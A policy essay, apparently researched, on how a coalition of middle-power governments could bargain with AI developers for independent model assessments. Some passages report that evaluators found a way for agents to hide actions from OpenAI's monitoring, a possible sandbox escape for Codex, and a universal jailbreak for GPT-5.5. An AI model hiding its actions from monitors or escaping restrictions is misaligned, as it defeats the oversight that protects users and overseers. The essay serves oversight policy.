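| EU AI Office | Documents, weights and employee-level access to models, on demand | AI Act | EU | The Commission, which must protect business secrets | Fines, or withdrawal from 27 countries |
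| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Not yet tested | State law | Developers | Foreign governments have no right to the full report | Another audit the next year |
| Medical device audits | Factories, records and staff | Regulators' joint rules; compulsory in Canada | Manufacturers | Regulators get the full report | Loss of a licence, or blocked imports |
| ICAO's audits | Aviation authorities' laws, files and staff | Membership of a UN agency | Member governments | ICAO | Other governments can restrict the country's airlines |

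### Deep access without authority

METR has the best access of any private assessor in the table, but Anthropic has no duty to act on what it finds. Developers still fix many of the flaws that outsiders report. During their three weeks at OpenAI in summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards.

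METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's patches to its monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The assessors could not independently disclose the redactions. A foreign government reading the summary would know that OpenAI said it had repaired its monitoring, but not whether the repair worked.

UK AISI considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem and released the model, even though the institute had been unable to test the final safeguards properly.

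In both cases, the flaw put OpenAI or its customers at risk, so the company had its own reasons to repair it. Assessors need authority when they want something against the developer's interests, such as delaying a release by two weeks while they check the repair.

### Authority with little capacity

The European Commission can demand access that UK AISI can only request, but its AI Office probably has too few technical staff to make much use of that power. A developer may therefore expect requests for documents but not a serious examination of its model weights.

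UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have similar mandates but belong to very different governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the agreements that gave the American institute early access to models in 2024 were not legally binding. CAISI also has much less money than UK AISI. But a developer has more to fear from a bad result at CAISI, because the US government can stop the developer from selling abroad.

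Washington's power to restrict models gives it less influence over safety than one might expect, because a threat makes a developer safer only if the developer knows how to avoid the penalty. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Fable 5 had been through government testing before the order that led Anthropic to suspend it, so doing well in the tests did not protect the company.

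American states can also use the courts. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over records, so the case may reveal evidence that no outside assessor could publish. But lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved before this one ends.

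### Shared methods without access to developers

The International Network's members have not used it to examine a developer. Their agreed tests could still help a government negotiate, because a developer would find it easier to satisfy ten governments at once and harder to exploit differences between their results.

The Paris Call could connect the Network's work more closely to developers. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised a common framework for evaluating models that would draw on that work, according to ABC Color. The framework would give particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. The Network's guidance does not yet cover most problems specific to testing agents. If the institutes do not cover those problems soon, developers will probably have a large say in how outsiders test for loss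 of control.

### Findings tied to sales

Independent funding does not by itself give an assessor leverage. Device regulators have more influence over manufacturers than METR has over AI developers, even though manufacturers pay their auditors and METR takes no payment from developers. METR's donors cannot make a developer give METR access, and UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its £360 million in funding.

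Funding affects whether governments believe the findings. A government is unlikely to risk a trade dispute over a report if it suspects that the assessors understated risks to please a developer that paid them, or exaggerated risks to please a donor. Device regulators can use findings that manufacturers paid for because they check the auditors' work themselves.

Manufacturers cooperate largely because the results reach officials who can refuse a licence or block imports. Those officials read the full report, regardless of how much of it is published. An AI ministry that has only a redacted summary is in a much weaker position because the developer can answer any demand by claiming that the redacted material resolves the concern.

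### A simple bargaining condition

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a coalition asks a developer for access and threatens to restrict its sales if it refuses. The developer agrees when

p × s × R > K

where R is its annual revenue in the member countries, s is the share of that revenue at risk, p is the chance that the members will act, and K is the cost of cooperating. K includes staff time, security and the risk of leaks.

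| Situation | R | s | p | Value of the threat | More than K, at $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole coalition | $10 billion | 0.2 | 0.05 | $100 million | Yes |
| One member with a tenth of the market | $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.05 | $10 million | No |
| The whole coalition, facing retaliation | $10 billion | 0.2 | 0.01 | $20 million | No |

The coalition's threat works if the developer thinks the chance of action is above 1.5%, while a member on its own would need to convince the developer that the chance was above 15%.

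Ten governments acting separately, each with a threat worth $10 million, would also threaten the developer with $100 million in total. But if each demanded its own $30 million assessment, the developer would lose less by refusing all ten. Later assessments would probably cost it less than the first, so the advantage of acting jointly would be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, much of that advantage comes from accepting one shared assessment. The governments do not have to promise the same response, provided the developer thinks enough of them might act.

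Getting access is also easier than getting a flaw fixed. Suppose the assessors find a problem that would cost the developer $200 million to fix, mostly from delaying a product. The $100 million threat that secured access would be too small to make the developer fix it, so the chance of government action would have to rise above 10%. The finding might raise that chance, since a government can defend a ban more easily when it has evidence of danger.

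The condition leaves out the developer's reputation. If ten governments announced that a company had refused an inspection, private customers might leave too, and the loss would be larger than the formula suggests. It also leaves out the developer's own wish for a credible review. Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access without a coalition threatening their sales, presumably because they expected to gain more than they would lose.

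The condition also leaves out the value of information to a government that makes no threat. If a ministry keeps an AI agent away from its tax records because of a finding, the assessment has been useful even if the developer changes nothing.

### Whether members need the models more than developers need them

A threat to restrict sales is hard to believe if the members would suffer more than the developer. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that by default most countries without their own frontier models will get the risks of AI and few of its benefits. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), he listed closing markets to American models among the choices that could leave middle powers worse off. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Banning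 a leading model over an audit would make that adaptation harder.

Forethought sees an advantage in the same dependence, because AI companies lose more by cutting off a country that uses their models heavily. That gives a developer good reason to keep serving its customers, but it does not make those customers more willing to leave. Suppose the members in the illustration double their purchases, raising R to $20 billion, but become so dependent that p falls from 5% to 1%. The value of their threat then falls from $100 million to $40 million.

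Governments can gain leverage over developers by requiring joint assessment for a small part of the market. A health ministry, for example, could buy AI agents for hospitals only from developers that accept the assessment, and leave private companies free to use any model. If one good developer accepts, the ministry loses little, and those that refuse lose a contract to a competitor. This would fail if every developer refused, or if only one model could do the job.

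Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) supports using public purchasing for a different purpose, recommending that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their budgets to building up suppliers of robots and industrial AI. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, about 13.6% of the EU's GDP. Only a small part of that can go to frontier models, so the total overstates what a developer could lose, but a developer that hopes to sell to governments will also consider future contracts.

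World Trade Organization rules and the EU's own procurement law limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings thinks governments could use the security exceptions if they based their conditions on security, performance and reciprocity as well as nationality. An assessment that applies to every bidder, including European companies such as Mistral, should be easier to defend than a preference for European companies.

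Governments also need a realistic way to switch suppliers. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns that countries that assume AI will always be available somewhere may end up scrambling for access, even on coercive terms. Brookings recommends keeping workloads portable, so that a ministry can move its data and software to another supplier. Portability costs money in normal times, but a ministry that would need two years to switch cannot credibly threaten to leave soon.

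### Whether the host state would allow it

The US government can defeat the coalition by raising the developer's cost of cooperating (K) or by making the coalition's members afraid to act. In the illustration, it would be enough for American pressure to raise K above $100 million. An export order would make some kinds of access illegal, and the coalition could not easily offset that with commercial threats.

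Brookings expects Washington to react even to a carefully presented middle-power project. The US could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use the legal framework for restricting semiconductor imports, or use its security relationships to discourage governments from joining. Leicht told Reed he also worries about retaliation on unrelated issues, such as tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. He does not think AI policy has a clever answer to such retaliation, because a country can resist it only by being more powerful in general.

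Some evidence suggests that Washington dislikes rival groupings. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, which Reuters reported on in August. According to the draft, a country cannot combine its commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But the wording is broad enough to cover a joint assessor that Washington opposed.

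Middle powers do have things the United States needs, and writers disagree about how to use them:

- **Brookings** lists chip-making machines, optics, memory chips and semiconductor materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It argues that governments should not use these as threats, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The mutual dependence should instead give both sides a reason for restraint.
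- **Forethought** would trade chips, data centres and diplomatic support for guaranteed access to American models. It thinks middle powers need a credible alternative, which means being willing to sell chips and semiconductor equipment to China if the US shuts them out. At a later stage, it would even have them demand kill switches on American data centres.
- **Leicht** wants middle powers to control bottlenecks in manufacturing and the supply of AI inputs, so that the US depends on them too. He prefers to do this within an American-led supply chain.

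The threat Forethought describes, that the Netherlands would send its best chip-making machines to China, is much too large for a dispute about an audit. The US government is unlikely to believe that the Netherlands would do this because OpenAI had refused an interview. If it did believe the threat, the resulting crisis could do more harm than the missing interview. Governments also need their bargaining power to keep access to the models, and may not want to use it on inspections.

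Brookings' approach carries less risk, but it is unclear whether mutual dependence produces restraint. In June, the US ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users even though the US already depended on European, Japanese and South Korean technology. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that economic ties are enough only while AI is mainly a civilian technology. If Washington comes to see frontier models mainly as security assets, lost sales will probably influence it less.

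Europe is trying to build up what it can offer. On 2 December, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other European companies committed to joint AI projects, which the French presidency estimated could add as much as €150 billion a year to the European economy between 2030 and 2035. Even if that estimate is right, the gains will come too late to help much in a dispute in 2027.

Middle powers with their own frontier model would not need to ask for access to other countries' models. Leicht estimates that building one would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is roughly 2,000 times what a team of fifty assessors might cost, which is about $60 million a year. The project would need perhaps three million advanced chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and the US could withhold both. Leicht thinks the project will probably not happen.

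A coalition cannot win a commercial fight with a determined US government, so the best reply to this objection is to try to avoid the fight. CAISI could join the assessment, the assessors could work at sites in the United States, and the US government could receive the findings along with everyone else. It would gain information about its own companies that CAISI may lack the staff to collect. The members could also agree in advance to exclude military systems, which would remove one of the US government's better reasons to refuse.

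Britain's experience gives this approach limited support. Narayan lobbied to restore UK AISI's early access, according to a Telegraph report summarised by NDTV Profit, but nobody outside the talks knows how much this contributed to the White House's reported change of position. The US government may not have been the only obstacle. Kelly cites a report in which British officials saw the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If they were right, pressure on the developers could still help.

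### Private deals

A developer or the United States could offer one member something better than a share in the joint assessment. Leicht predicts in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI will soon be "scarce and selective", which would make such offers more tempting. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, but it has also become the first international partner in the American Stargate data-centre project and gained access to advanced models, according to Chatham House. It would have a lot to lose by joining a boycott. Forethought's proposal to exchange data centres for guaranteed access would also be easier for one rich country to negotiate than for ten.

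A coalition can keep enough leverage to obtain access even if some members accept private deals. If ten equal members each contribute $10 million to the value of the threat, any four exceed a K of $30 million, so the other six could accept deals without defeating the request. The margin would be smaller in practice because the largest market might receive the first offer, and its departure would make the developer doubt the remaining members' threat.

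Members also need a reason to stay. Brookings proposes that access to shared resources should depend on continued contributions, and that members should be free to work with American or Chinese companies as long as they do not undermine the coalition. Under similar rules for joint assessments, a member could accept early access to a model, but would lose access to the confidential findings if it promised the developer not to act on them. A government that relies on those findings to protect its hospitals would therefore have a reason to stay committed to the coalition.

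The threat of exclusion deters private deals only if the findings are good. In the first year, before the assessors have found anything, a member loses very little by being excluded, while a private deal may bring it a data centre. Chatham House thinks sharing works best when governments face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline, and that small groups may coordinate more easily than large, diverse ones. It would therefore be better to start with five governments that buy the same kind of agent than with twenty that have signed a declaration.

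EU membership makes it harder for the US to bargain countries out of the coalition one by one, because a single member state cannot bargain away the Commission's power to restrict a general-purpose model. But if the US offered the Commission something valuable in a trade negotiation, one Commission decision could withdraw all 27 countries from the coalition's threat.

### Whether agreement would weaken the findings

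If ten governments have to agree on a text, it may be very cautious. The Paris Call is less demanding of developers than the Call for Control, and the Network's guidance omits much of what its members found hardest to test. A joint assessor could end up reporting only findings that no member or developer objects to.

However, governments can agree on the questions, access and method before anyone knows the result, and leave the findings to the assessors, as medical device regulators do. Governments also have less reason to fight over the wording of the findings if each can respond to them differently.

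An assessor working alone also faces pressure. METR avoided comparisons between companies to protect its working relationships, and at OpenAI it accepted a public summary whose redactions it could not disclose on its own. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI set different terms for each of its four assessors, giving them very different amounts of time and access. A joint assessor could insist on one set of terms, because a developer that ended the assessor's access would have to explain the decision to ten governments at once.

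The choice of questions is harder to protect from the interests of member governments. Chatham House notes that France and Canada have given substantial backing to Mistral and Cohere respectively. Each government might not want the assessors to look closely at the company it backs. A government that uses a developer's models for intelligence work might also object to questions about those uses. Members could reduce this problem by letting any three of them add a question to the assessment, so that no single government could block a subject.
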